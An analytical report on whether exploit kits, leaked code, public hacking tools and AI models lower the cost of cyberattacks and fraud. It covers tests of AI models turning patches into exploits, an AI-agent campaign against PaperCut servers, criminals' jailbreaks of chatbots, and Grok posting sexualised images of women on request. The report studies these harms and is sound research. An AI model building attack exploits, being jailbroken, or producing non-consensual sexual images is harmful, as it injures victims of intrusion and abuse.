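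Drive-by downloads spread 32 families of malicious software. Kits delivered at least 11 of the 17 most popular families, and Blackhole alone delivered nine. The families included programs that stole banking passwords, fake antivirus products that charged victims to remove imaginary infections, and "droppers" that installed other criminals' software for a fee. Many separate groups evidently used the same few kits.

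Grier and colleagues counted websites and programs, but could not measure the skill of the people behind them. The nine families that used Blackhole may have belonged to newcomers who could not write an exploit, or to experienced groups that had stopped writing their own.

### Old flaws, new customers

The makers of the Blackhole exploit kit made their money largely from flaws that vendors had already fixed. *State of Web Exploit Kits* (Jones, 2012), a study from Hewlett-Packard's security laboratory, found that patches for the Java flaws it targeted were available before the exploits were added to the kit. Those exploits still worked up to 80% of the time because so many people had not updated Java. The kit's makers had adapted at least one of them from a public proof of concept.

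Jones found that kits rarely included zero-days, apparently because older exploits worked well enough that kit makers had little reason to buy or find new ones. But Group-IB describes zero-days as a particular weapon of Paunch's. The two accounts may partly concern different products. According to Krebs on Security (2016), Paunch bought exploits from other criminals for a more exclusive kit called Cool, which rented for $10,000 a month. Ordinary Blackhole customers paid far less and mostly got old exploits.

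The first premise of the "already available" argument was true for most of what Blackhole offered. The flaws were public, and so was exploit code for some of them. But a criminal who had read about a Java flaw still had to build a reliable exploit, keep it hidden from antivirus software, and replace it when it stopped working. With a kit, the criminal could pay someone else to do all this.

Security companies were confident that this brought in beginners. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* puts the tools within reach of "even the nontechnical", and other companies made similar claims, but none tested what customers could do without a kit. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) offers some indirect support. In the criminal market it studied, exploits in kits cost much less apiece than those sold in other ways, because each kit bundled so many. The paper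 suggests that low prices may attract "wannabe-criminals" and lead to more attacks, but it did not observe this. Blackhole also seems to have become much more popular after a free version came out around May 2011, so price probably mattered to some of its users.

Paunch's arrest in October 2013 gave a further hint about customers' skills. The service that updated Blackhole shut down almost at once. Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013) predicted that renters' exploits would become outdated, while people who hosted the kit themselves might keep it going if they were "savvy enough". Sophos' *Cutwail Spam Swapping Blackhole for Magnitude Exploit Kit* reported that one group soon switched the links in its spam from Blackhole to a rival kit, Magnitude. That group evidently preferred a new supplier to maintaining exploits itself, perhaps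 because it lacked the skill or just had better uses for its time.

Krebs reports that most of Paunch's customers used Blackhole to build networks of computers infected with Zeus and Citadel, programs for stealing from bank accounts. They still had to run those networks and recruit money mules to get the money out, so exploit kits probably helped people who could organise a fraud but couldn't write an exploit, and did much less for complete beginners. More recently, Hughes and colleagues concluded that technical skill has only marginal importance in cybercrime economies, as one would expect where criminals can buy most of the technical work.

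### Why the kits declined

Trend Micro's *Exploit Kit* lists by year the kits the company knew of. An active kit is one that criminals were still using or had just released.

| Year | New kits | Active kits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 2 |
| 2007 | 5 | 6 |
| 2008 | 3 | 7 |
| 2009 | 12 | 14 |
| 2010 | 6 | 11 |
| 2011 | 5 | 13 |
| 2012 | 20 | 26 |
| 2013 | 14 | 28 |
| 2014 | 3 | 16 |
| 2015 | 2 | 10 |
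| 2016 (first half) | 0 | 7 |

These counts are a poor guide to the number of attacks. In 2015 there were only ten active kits, but Trend Micro recorded 27 million kit attacks, more than half of them from one kit, Angler. The total fell to 8.8 million in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). Companies also disagree about what to count. Recorded Future's *Microsoft Targeted by 8 of 10 Top Vulnerabilities in 2018* gives 62 new kits for 2016, whereas Trend Micro had listed none in the first half of that year. But Recorded Future's counts also fall, to ten new kits in 2017 and five in 2018.

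One explanation for the decline is arrests. Cisco (2014) reported that the number of active kits had dropped by 87% by mid-2014, and dated the fall from Paunch's arrest. However, Blackhole was already fading. Lemos (2013) reported in *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* that it made up only 4% of the infections the security company Sophos saw in August 2013, two months before the arrest. Removing a kit with 4% of the market can't by itself explain a fall of 87%, though the arrest may have frightened other kit makers into stopping.

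The evidence is stronger for Angler. In 2016, Russian police arrested 50 people whom investigators linked to it, and Angler attacks on Trend Micro's customers fell from 3.4 million in the first quarter to almost none in the second half of the year. As Angler faded, the makers of a competing kit, Neutrino, doubled their price from $3,500 to $7,000 a month. The increase suggests that criminals still wanted kits and had fewer to choose from, because if they had lost interest, Neutrino's price should have fallen.

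Changes in software explain better than arrests why no kit ever regained Angler's position. Kits depended on browsers and on plug-ins, which are add-on programs such as Java and Adobe's Flash Player that run content inside web pages. Chen and Li found that kit makers had stopped adding Java exploits by 2014 and added only one new Internet Explorer exploit after Microsoft strengthened the browser that year. The kits came to rely on Flash instead, but Adobe then announced that it would end Flash in 2020. An analyst at the security company Proofpoint told Dark Reading that developers and organisations were patching so quickly that kits no longer gave criminals a reasonable return.

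Recorded Future likewise attributes the decline to safer browsers, better patching and criminals' growing preference for specific victims. The effects of automatic updates and the end of plug-ins are hard to separate because both happened over the same years. Both would also have made it less worthwhile to replace a kit whose makers were in prison. The most likely explanation is that arrests caused the sudden drops and safer software prevented a recovery. However, according to Intelligent CISO's *Fluctuation in the exploit kit market*, researchers never confirmed why most of the kits disappeared.

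Kits did not vanish completely. Malwarebytes' *Exploit kits* (2019) found six still in use that winter, some aimed mainly at South Korea and other parts of Asia.

### Mirai and its imitators

Kit makers charged for their work and tried to keep their code secret, but Mirai's creator gave the code away. The Mirai program took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, and used them to flood websites with traffic. It could take them over mostly because their owners had never changed the factory passwords. This weakness was well known, and the code of a similar program, BASHLITE, had leaked in 2015. Mirai's creator posted its source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, ten days after a Mirai attack on the Krebs on Security website.

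*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the program for seven months and identified 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that many different operators ran their own versions. Three weeks after the release, one of those versions disrupted Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach. In 2020, a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part.

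The number of infected devices did not grow in proportion to the number of operators. It stayed at roughly 200,000 to 300,000 for much of the autumn, peaked at about 600,000 in late November after someone added a way to infect another group of home routers, and then fell. The versions were competing for the same badly protected devices, so newcomers often gained devices that other operators lost. The release therefore seems to have increased the number of people who could attack, and the variety of their targets, more than it increased total attack capacity.

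Even so, dividing the devices among more operators can increase harm. One owner with 300,000 devices might attack only a few business rivals, while 30 owners with 10,000 each could attack a wider range of targets, because each has different grudges and customers. Arresting the code's creators could not withdraw it, because it was already public. Three men pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating the original Mirai, but by then other people had been using and changing the code for more than a year.

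### Who uses public attack tools

Mirai's code came from a criminal, but security researchers also publish attack tools. People in the field have argued for years about whether they should, without much evidence on either side. Litvak (2020) sets out both positions in *Advanced Pasta Threat*. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and spare them from developing their own. Supporters say the tools help defenders and bring new people into an understaffed profession.

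Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to map which groups used which public attack tools. Many of these tools are libraries, code that attackers build into their own programs, so a victim may never see the tool's name. In *The OST map*, Litvak describes compiling the leading tools in many configurations to collect the patterns that each one leaves in a finished program. Litvak then searched a database of millions of malicious files for those patterns to find which attackers had reused the code. For tools written as scripts, Litvak relied on security companies' published reports.

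The map covered 129 tools, according to ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020), though The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) gives figures that add up to 109. Groups at every level used them, from low-end criminal gangs to government hackers. The most widely adopted were libraries for hiding code inside other programs' memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving through a network that attackers had already entered.

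The least skilled groups copied code without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that gave away its origin. More capable criminals adapted the tools to fit their own. Government hackers sometimes used public tools to avoid being identified. Turla, a well-resourced spying group, began break-ins with Metasploit, which so many people use that a failed attempt revealed almost nothing about who had made it. Litvak (2020), in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, concludes that weak groups use public tools to fill gaps in their abilities, and strong ones to free resources for other work. In the expected-harm formula, filling gaps mainly adds attackers, while freeing resources adds attempts.

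Two of the findings show that attackers don't always use tools that are released for free. They rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even when the tools were obviously powerful. They also made little use of the public tools for stealing passwords, which Litvak attributed to better ones already being on sale in underground forums, so the "already available" argument was probably right for password-stealing tools.

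The finding about difficult tools suggests that ease of use affects adoption, but the map can't prove it, because difficult tools may also do things that few attackers need. The search may also have missed some of the skilled groups most able to use such tools, since they are better at disguising borrowed code. Criminals hardly used Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, in 2018, and Recorded Future similarly guesses that exploiting them may have been too hard.

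Litvak nevertheless concluded from the finding that researchers who publish attack tools should make them harder to use or, where that isn't possible, at least build in unusual values that defenders can recognise. Making a tool harder to use will put off busy defenders as well as careless criminals. Adding recognisable values has less of a drawback, because a professional tester usually has permission to test the system and loses little by being recognised, unless the test is meant to be secret.

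Reuse can also help defenders. Intezer searched for one popular library and found many samples of software from the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, hardly any of which antivirus products had detected. Litvak still had doubts about complete remote-control tools, which give an intruder most of what they need for the next break-in. He told The Daily Swig that nobody had hard data on the benefits of publishing such tools.

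Attackers still use public tools, but the ones they prefer change over time. BI.ZONE's *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024) found tools made for security testing in 12% of the attacks it recorded. Attackers were replacing well-known tools with obscure ones, such as the open-source program Havoc, because security products were less likely to detect the obscure ones. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found attackers using AdaptixC2, a newer open-source tool made for professional testers.

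By 2026, attackers were combining public tools with AI. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, revised May 2026), a page in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists publicly available tools among those used in the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government agencies. The CyberStrikeAI platform also relies on such tools. Making tools complicated, as Litvak advised, may offer less protection than it did in 2020 if AI can supply the understanding needed to use them.

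### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows how many attacks these tools added, because nobody has observed the same years without them. Krebs considers Blackhole perhaps the most important force behind an explosion of online fraud in the early 2010s. That may be right, but the source code of Zeus, a ready-made piece of banking malware, leaked in 2011, and this could have increased fraud even if criminals had needed another way onto victims' computers.

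Comparing attacks before and after a tool disappears gives partial evidence of its effect. Information Security Buzz's *Blackhole Arrests* reported that Trend Micro saw no major spam campaigns using Blackhole or any similar kit in the two weeks after Paunch's arrest. Counting only kit attacks could overstate how much crime the arrest prevented, however. Softpedia's *Experts Find Link Between BlackHole Author's Arrest and Emergence of CryptoLocker* reported that some of the computers that had been sending Blackhole spam soon began sending a program that installed CryptoLocker, an early form of ransomware. When kits declined again in 2016, Proofpoint saw a dramatic increase in malicious email.

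Criminals who lost a kit could therefore often find another way to infect people, so the harm that kits added was less than the total harm done with them. It could still have been large, because email attacks usually need the victim to open or run something, whereas a kit could infect someone who had only visited a hacked news site. To estimate the added harm, researchers would have had to follow the same criminals before and after they lost the kit and count everyone they infected, by any method.

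Litvak's map has the same limitation. Finding a public library inside a group's software proves the group used it, but the group might have written a replacement in a week or been unable to write one. Mirai comes closest to a usable before-and-after comparison, because its code became public on a known date and researchers were already counting infected devices. But manufacturers kept selling cameras with factory passwords, and other programs were competing to infect them, so some of the later attacks would probably have happened without the release.

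## AI and software flaws that already have patches

Once a vendor publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see what changed. The flaw is then public, but an attacker still has to turn it into an exploit. AI models can now do much of that work, which makes patched flaws the clearest current case of automating a known attack.

Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Owners who updated during those weeks were safe from attackers who had to work from the patch.

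### Tests on Firefox and Windows

In their June 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues gave six of Anthropic's models the 18 Firefox patches, all for the part of the browser that runs JavaScript programs in web pages. The models received the public fix and copies of the program from before and after it, but not the original bug report or internet access. Each model had three attempts at every flaw. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version and not the new one.

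The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw would let someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the finished program, which is considerably harder. All 21 flaws dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the answers from it.

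| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview: proofs of concept | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview: time to the first | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mythos Preview: time to all of them | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Mythos Preview: working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8: proofs of concept | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8: working exploits | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in model usage fees. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

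The weaker models were much better at crashing software than at taking control of it. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each crashed Windows with 13 of the 21 flaws. Opus 4.8 came close to a full Windows exploit in several attempts, but none of the three built one. On Firefox, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one exploit, while the older Opus 4.5 produced only two proofs of concept and no exploits. The Windows proofs of concept alone would make Opus 4.8 look nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

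The models also differed in reliability. When three of them had 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. This difference may matter little to an attacker, who needs only one success and can try again at little cost.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads its own updates. Even so, the typical fix in the test had been public for 19 days before Firefox's maker, Mozilla, released the version containing it. Mythos Preview would have produced its first exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before that release.

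Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one whose exploitation Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think the forecasts reflect what human researchers can do. If so, companies that use them to decide which patches can wait may be delaying the wrong ones.

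### What the tests leave out

None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox ones worked outside the full browser, and the Windows ones are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The tests also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

The researchers had switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the scores may be higher than an ordinary customer could get with them. Anthropic has also limited access to Mythos Preview. These restrictions may not offer protection for long. If open-weight models' lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks also applies to building exploits, open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would have appeared between August and November.

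Anthropic was also testing its own products, and it benefits when they look capable. Its researchers chose the flaws and designed the scoring, though the scoring was fairly strict. The reported times are the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker who tried only once would often do worse.

No human experts worked on the same flaws, so the study did not measure uplift. Mandiant's figures are a poor substitute for that comparison, because a model in a test starts work immediately, while a real attacker may not look at a flaw for weeks. Human attackers probably spent part of the month they took on other things.

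Xiao and colleagues' Windows results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise. Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 13 of the 21 flaws, and a few thousand dollars would have paid for only one or two of the successes. Security specialists had also built the model's test environment. But even $2,000 is much less than several weeks of a specialist's pay.

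How much AI adds to the risk depends on who uses it. Judging by the cost estimates in the Google study of famous attacks, groups that could already write exploits would gain fairly little, and the larger effect would come from people who lacked only that skill.

### The PaperCut campaign

Several of the steps missing from the tests appeared in a late summer 2026 attack involving PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August, PaperCut's maker published an advisory about two flaws, which some attackers had already been using in secret. Within a day, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

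GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of decoy systems, reconstructed what one attacker did next. The attacker, a person or group that probably spoke Russian, directed hundreds of AI agents. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. GreyNoise doesn't say which version of the model they used.

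The attacker began work on 31 August, four days after the advisory. Just under four hours later the attacker broke into the first real server, in Australia, and about two hours after that had full control of the victim's network. The main campaign started the next morning, and the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the following afternoon the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

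The attacker got much less out of most of these break-ins than full control:

| How far the attacker got | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Took deeper secrets from the system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

Part of this drop fits the argument about limiting steps. Getting into a vulnerable server was almost instant, but going further depended on how well each organisation had protected the rest of its network. But the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins when GreyNoise last looked, so 12 may be well below the number of networks the attacker could reach. The full takeovers each took between 5 and 144 minutes.

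The agents were also hard to control. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the compromised servers were in countries on that list. Automation can therefore harm people the attacker meant to spare.

It is harder to tell how much AI added to the campaign. GreyNoise had linked the same internet address to attacks on several other companies' products since early July, so the attacker was not a beginner. On the first day, the attacker searched for exploits others had published, but GreyNoise doesn't report whether the search found any. Attacking hundreds of targets at once doesn't require AI, as Mirai showed in 2016.

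AI made more difference to the work that used to need a person's attention. The attacker went from an empty folder to a working break-in within an afternoon, and when a bug appeared during the campaign, the agents found and fixed it. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second company's account based on recovered project files, describes AI helping to manage the campaign as well as write code. A skilled team could have done all this without AI, but it would probably have taken them more than two days.

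The damage is also uncertain because GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or sell the access. If nobody uses the access, the victims of the 440 break-ins may have to pay for little more than the clean-up.

### Reports from Google and Amazon

Google found a more automated system that autumn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents. According to Riley, Google's researchers found an unprotected server running a program called exploit_agent. The program monitored patches for popular web applications, used several AI models to draft exploits from them, and ran the results without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully automated system of this kind against real targets.

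The same server held stolen data and tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from break-ins that involved no AI exploit. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google also noted that AI agents working without restrictions leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

The October attacks on PHP, a programming language many websites use, were much larger, at least in the number of attempts. PHP's developers released patches for two serious flaws on 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system. Whoever made that attempt can't have learned of the flaws from the patches.

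Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Riley (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that the attempts soon reached the millions. But the number of attempts doesn't show how many victims there were, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, described "limited success" among the criminals involved.

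The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that attackers with suspected links to China used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers. Although 25 is few compared with millions of attempts, a single break-in at a government-affiliated network could do more harm than hundreds of break-ins at print servers.

### Exploit speed and patching speed

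Faster exploits matter only if they are ready before the target installs the patch. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that the credit rating company Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws known to be under attack and 107 days for other flaws. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so patching may have sped up since. Axios notes that companies often have to test an update first in case it crashes their systems, and that installing it can mean taking those systems offline.

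Microsoft estimated in its October 2026 report that organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems, according to DIGIT's *Microsoft reveals how quickly AI is weaponising vulnerabilities* (2026). It put the median time from the discovery of a flaw "in the wild" to its weaponisation at well under 24 hours. "In the wild" usually refers to flaws that attackers are already using, and if Microsoft meant that, the time would be short almost by definition. The figure also can't be typical of all flaws, since attackers never use most of them.

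Suppose an exploit used to take 30 days to develop and now takes one. The table shows how long a machine is exposed to that exploit before its owner installs the patch.

| Patch installed after | Exposed when the exploit takes 30 days | Exposed when it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 29 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 59 days |
| 87 days | 57 days | 86 days |

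The first row uses the day on which Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, forces a restart, and the others use the figures from Microsoft and Moody's. Faster exploits change exposure most for organisations that patch within a month, because they used to finish before the exploit was ready. Xiao and colleagues likewise warn that even systems on a responsible patching schedule are now much easier targets. Justin Elze argued that faster exploits mainly endanger organisations that are slow to patch. Those organisations do have the longest exposure, but at Moody's median it grows by only about half.

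How quickly attackers can write exploits makes no difference for machines that nobody ever updates. Of Microsoft's detections of the five most-detected flaws, 58% involved a single flaw from 2020, for which attackers have had years to write exploits by hand.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Attackers are exploiting more new flaws than before. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

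To explain the increase, Google's researchers wrote that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to use AI on patches and published code than to look for unknown flaws. The increase may also have a simpler cause, because the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. If attackers exploited one in every 500 new flaws, a rise from 5,000 to 10,000 disclosures a month would increase the number of exploited flaws from 10 to 20, even if no attacker used AI.

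AI would still be partly responsible in that case, but because it is helping researchers find more flaws, not because it automates known attacks. The two are easy to confuse. In Google's own example, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, and six groups of attackers were using it within a week of its disclosure. AI's role in finding the flaw doesn't show whether any of those groups used AI to exploit it.

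The measured increase also varies by source. VulnCheck's count for 2025 was about seven times Google's, partly because VulnCheck includes older flaws that attackers had only just started to use. Its count rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026. Mosk's comparison of large companies found no clear increase, though it could not rule out a moderate one.

The PaperCut flaws would add only two to counts like these, even though they affected 395 organisations. If AI mainly helps attackers hit more targets with each exploit, most of its effect would not show up in these counts.

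According to DIGIT, Microsoft found that 30% of break-ins began with a user running something harmful and 20% with a valid account. The use of one trick that persuades people to run malicious commands themselves grew about eightfold between February and early May 2026. An overall rise in break-ins could therefore come largely from attacks that don't exploit software flaws.

Known cases of AI use are a poor guide to its total effect. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported finding AI-run attacks by attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals. But investigators tend to find AI use when an attacker is careless, as with the unprotected server that Google discovered, so careful attackers may be using it unnoticed. Security companies also have a commercial reason to emphasise AI in the cases they do find, even where ordinary software would have worked.

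A better test would compare flaws that AI has recently made much easier to exploit with flaws that were always easy to exploit. If AI is driving the increase, attacks should have grown most in the first group. Microsoft's forecasts would be a convenient way to check this, since attackers should now be exploiting more of the flaws that Microsoft rated as unlikely targets.

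## Whether offenders adopt cheaper tools

Known cases show that some attackers use AI, but not how many others tried it and gave up. Criminals discuss their attempts on forums where they sell tools, ask for help and complain about what isn't working. Hughes and colleagues' study, published in March 2026, is based mainly on those forums.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a collection of more than 100 million posts from hacking and fraud forums. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means getting an AI model to write a program from a plain description. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they kept the 97,895 matching threads started between the first of that month and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these by hand.

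The researchers drew 600 of those threads at random and used an AI model to select the other 2,603 as discussions of coding or hacking with AI. This selection made AI coding look far more common on the forums than it was, but it also meant they mostly read the threads where successful use of AI was most likely to appear.

### What criminals told each other

The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots that supposedly had no safety controls. Many forum users asked for free access to them, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. When one widely reported service closed, people who said they had developed it admitted it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions, and that anyone could have done the same.

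From early 2024, users talked less about these services and more about jailbreaks, ways of getting an ordinary chatbot to ignore its safety rules. By the end of that year, they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update the copy, but found them slower and less capable.

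People who could already program found AI helpful and used it much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone finding a new software flaw with a chatbot. They also found no market for AI agents that would run a criminal service, for example by managing hijacked computers or getting money out.

Offenders adopted AI mostly in schemes that were already automated. Spammers used it to fill websites with text that would attract search traffic and advertising money. Others used it to run social media bots or to talk to more people at once in romance scams. Each page or message earns very little, so these schemes had never been profitable without automation. AI made the text more varied and so harder for platforms to recognise as spam.

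Even these users still edited a lot by hand, and other uses of AI threatened their income. Website spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to AI companions instead.

### Why novices gained so little

Lower skill requirements were probably not what mattered most, because beginners on the forums, who should have gained the most from them, got little from AI coding tools. This was because they already had ready-made scripts, which experienced users sell, or give away once the scripts have become less effective. A beginner who used a chatbot instead had to know what to ask for and notice when the answer was wrong.

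The measured benefit of a new tool depends on the baseline. Suppose a task takes a beginner 20 hours by hand, 15 minutes with a script from a forum and 15 minutes with a chatbot. A researcher who compared the chatbot with working by hand would report an 80-fold gain, but a criminal who already had the script would gain nothing. When software already carries out an attack, more automation adds little because the existing tools already save most of the time.

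The "already available" argument works well here because the scripts are on the same forums, the same beginners can run them, and many are free. It works less well for attacks that nobody has packaged yet. After a vendor publishes a patch, there may be no script for the flaw for days or weeks. AI agents can fill that gap, as they may have done in the PaperCut campaign.

The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about invitation-only groups, and some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. People who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools worked well, somebody would have started selling them or boasting about them. That is a good argument for tools that are worth more to sell than to use, but a fraud gang with a system that doubles its income would probably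 not advertise it.

### Rising fraud losses

People who suspect that AI has made a significant difference often point to fraud, as one of Saxe's readers did. Losses that people in the United States and elsewhere reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose about fivefold in five years, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
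|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

The two largest percentage rises came before criminals could have made much use of ChatGPT, which was only a month old at the end of 2022. In dollars, losses grew by about $3 billion a year up to 2022 and $3.5 billion a year after that. AI may still have had an effect, since percentage growth might have slowed further without it. But losses were already rising quickly for other reasons, which persisted after ChatGPT came out.

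The pattern of growth also doesn't fit cheaper attacks well. Complaints rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. If AI had mainly let criminals attack more people, including people with less to lose, complaints should have multiplied and the average loss should have fallen. AI could still have contributed by making long scams more convincing. People may also not report small losses, which would hide some of the growth in cheap attacks.

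Cryptocurrency probably explains more of the increase. Complaints that mentioned it accounted for more than half of all reported losses. The largest source of losses in 2025, at $7.2 billion, was fraud in which criminals befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI attributes most of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour.

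Nobody can simply reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so a thief who persuades a victim to pay that way doesn't need a money mule to make the payment final. The thief still has to launder the money, but cryptocurrency has made one of the steps that used to limit such thefts much easier, without AI.

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of the total. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or about 4% of all losses. Even if AI caused all of these losses, total losses would still have risen by about 20% without it, instead of 26%. In business email scams, where a well-written message might seem especially useful, complaints mentioning AI accounted for only 1% of losses.

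The true figure could be much higher or lower. A victim who spent months chatting with a language model may never have suspected it, and the FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But someone who lost money in a fake "AI trading" fund could mention AI in the complaint even if the criminals used none. CyberScoop points out that the figures also exclude everyone who didn't report the crime.

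Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and attributes this partly to AI. Criminals use AI to personalise messages, impersonate bank staff and write call-centre scripts. They also use voice bots to talk to large numbers of people and pass the promising targets to a human. By Herley's reasoning about wasted effort, a bot that sorts targets with little human labour could matter more than one that only improves the wording.

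However, Europol doesn't estimate how much fraud AI has added, and it describes other changes that could have had a similar effect. In October 2025, police arrested a group that had been renting out about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 phone SIM cards. Customers had used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud. Automating account creation on this scale doesn't require a language model.

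The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Europol describes organised groups with call centres and employees, while Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. The researchers suspected that only more professional groups were using faked voices and video against companies. AI may have helped large fraud businesses while doing little for the beginners on the forums. Neither source can show how much those businesses would have grown without AI.

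### Faked sexual images and the Grok episode

Faked sexual images are also a known attack, but with them a simple tool had an obvious effect. People had made them in Photoshop for years, and the Telegram bot had already automated the work. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

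In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) measured what followed. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The reporters estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. They based this on a sample of 525,000 images, which they classified with two AI models and checked in part by hand.

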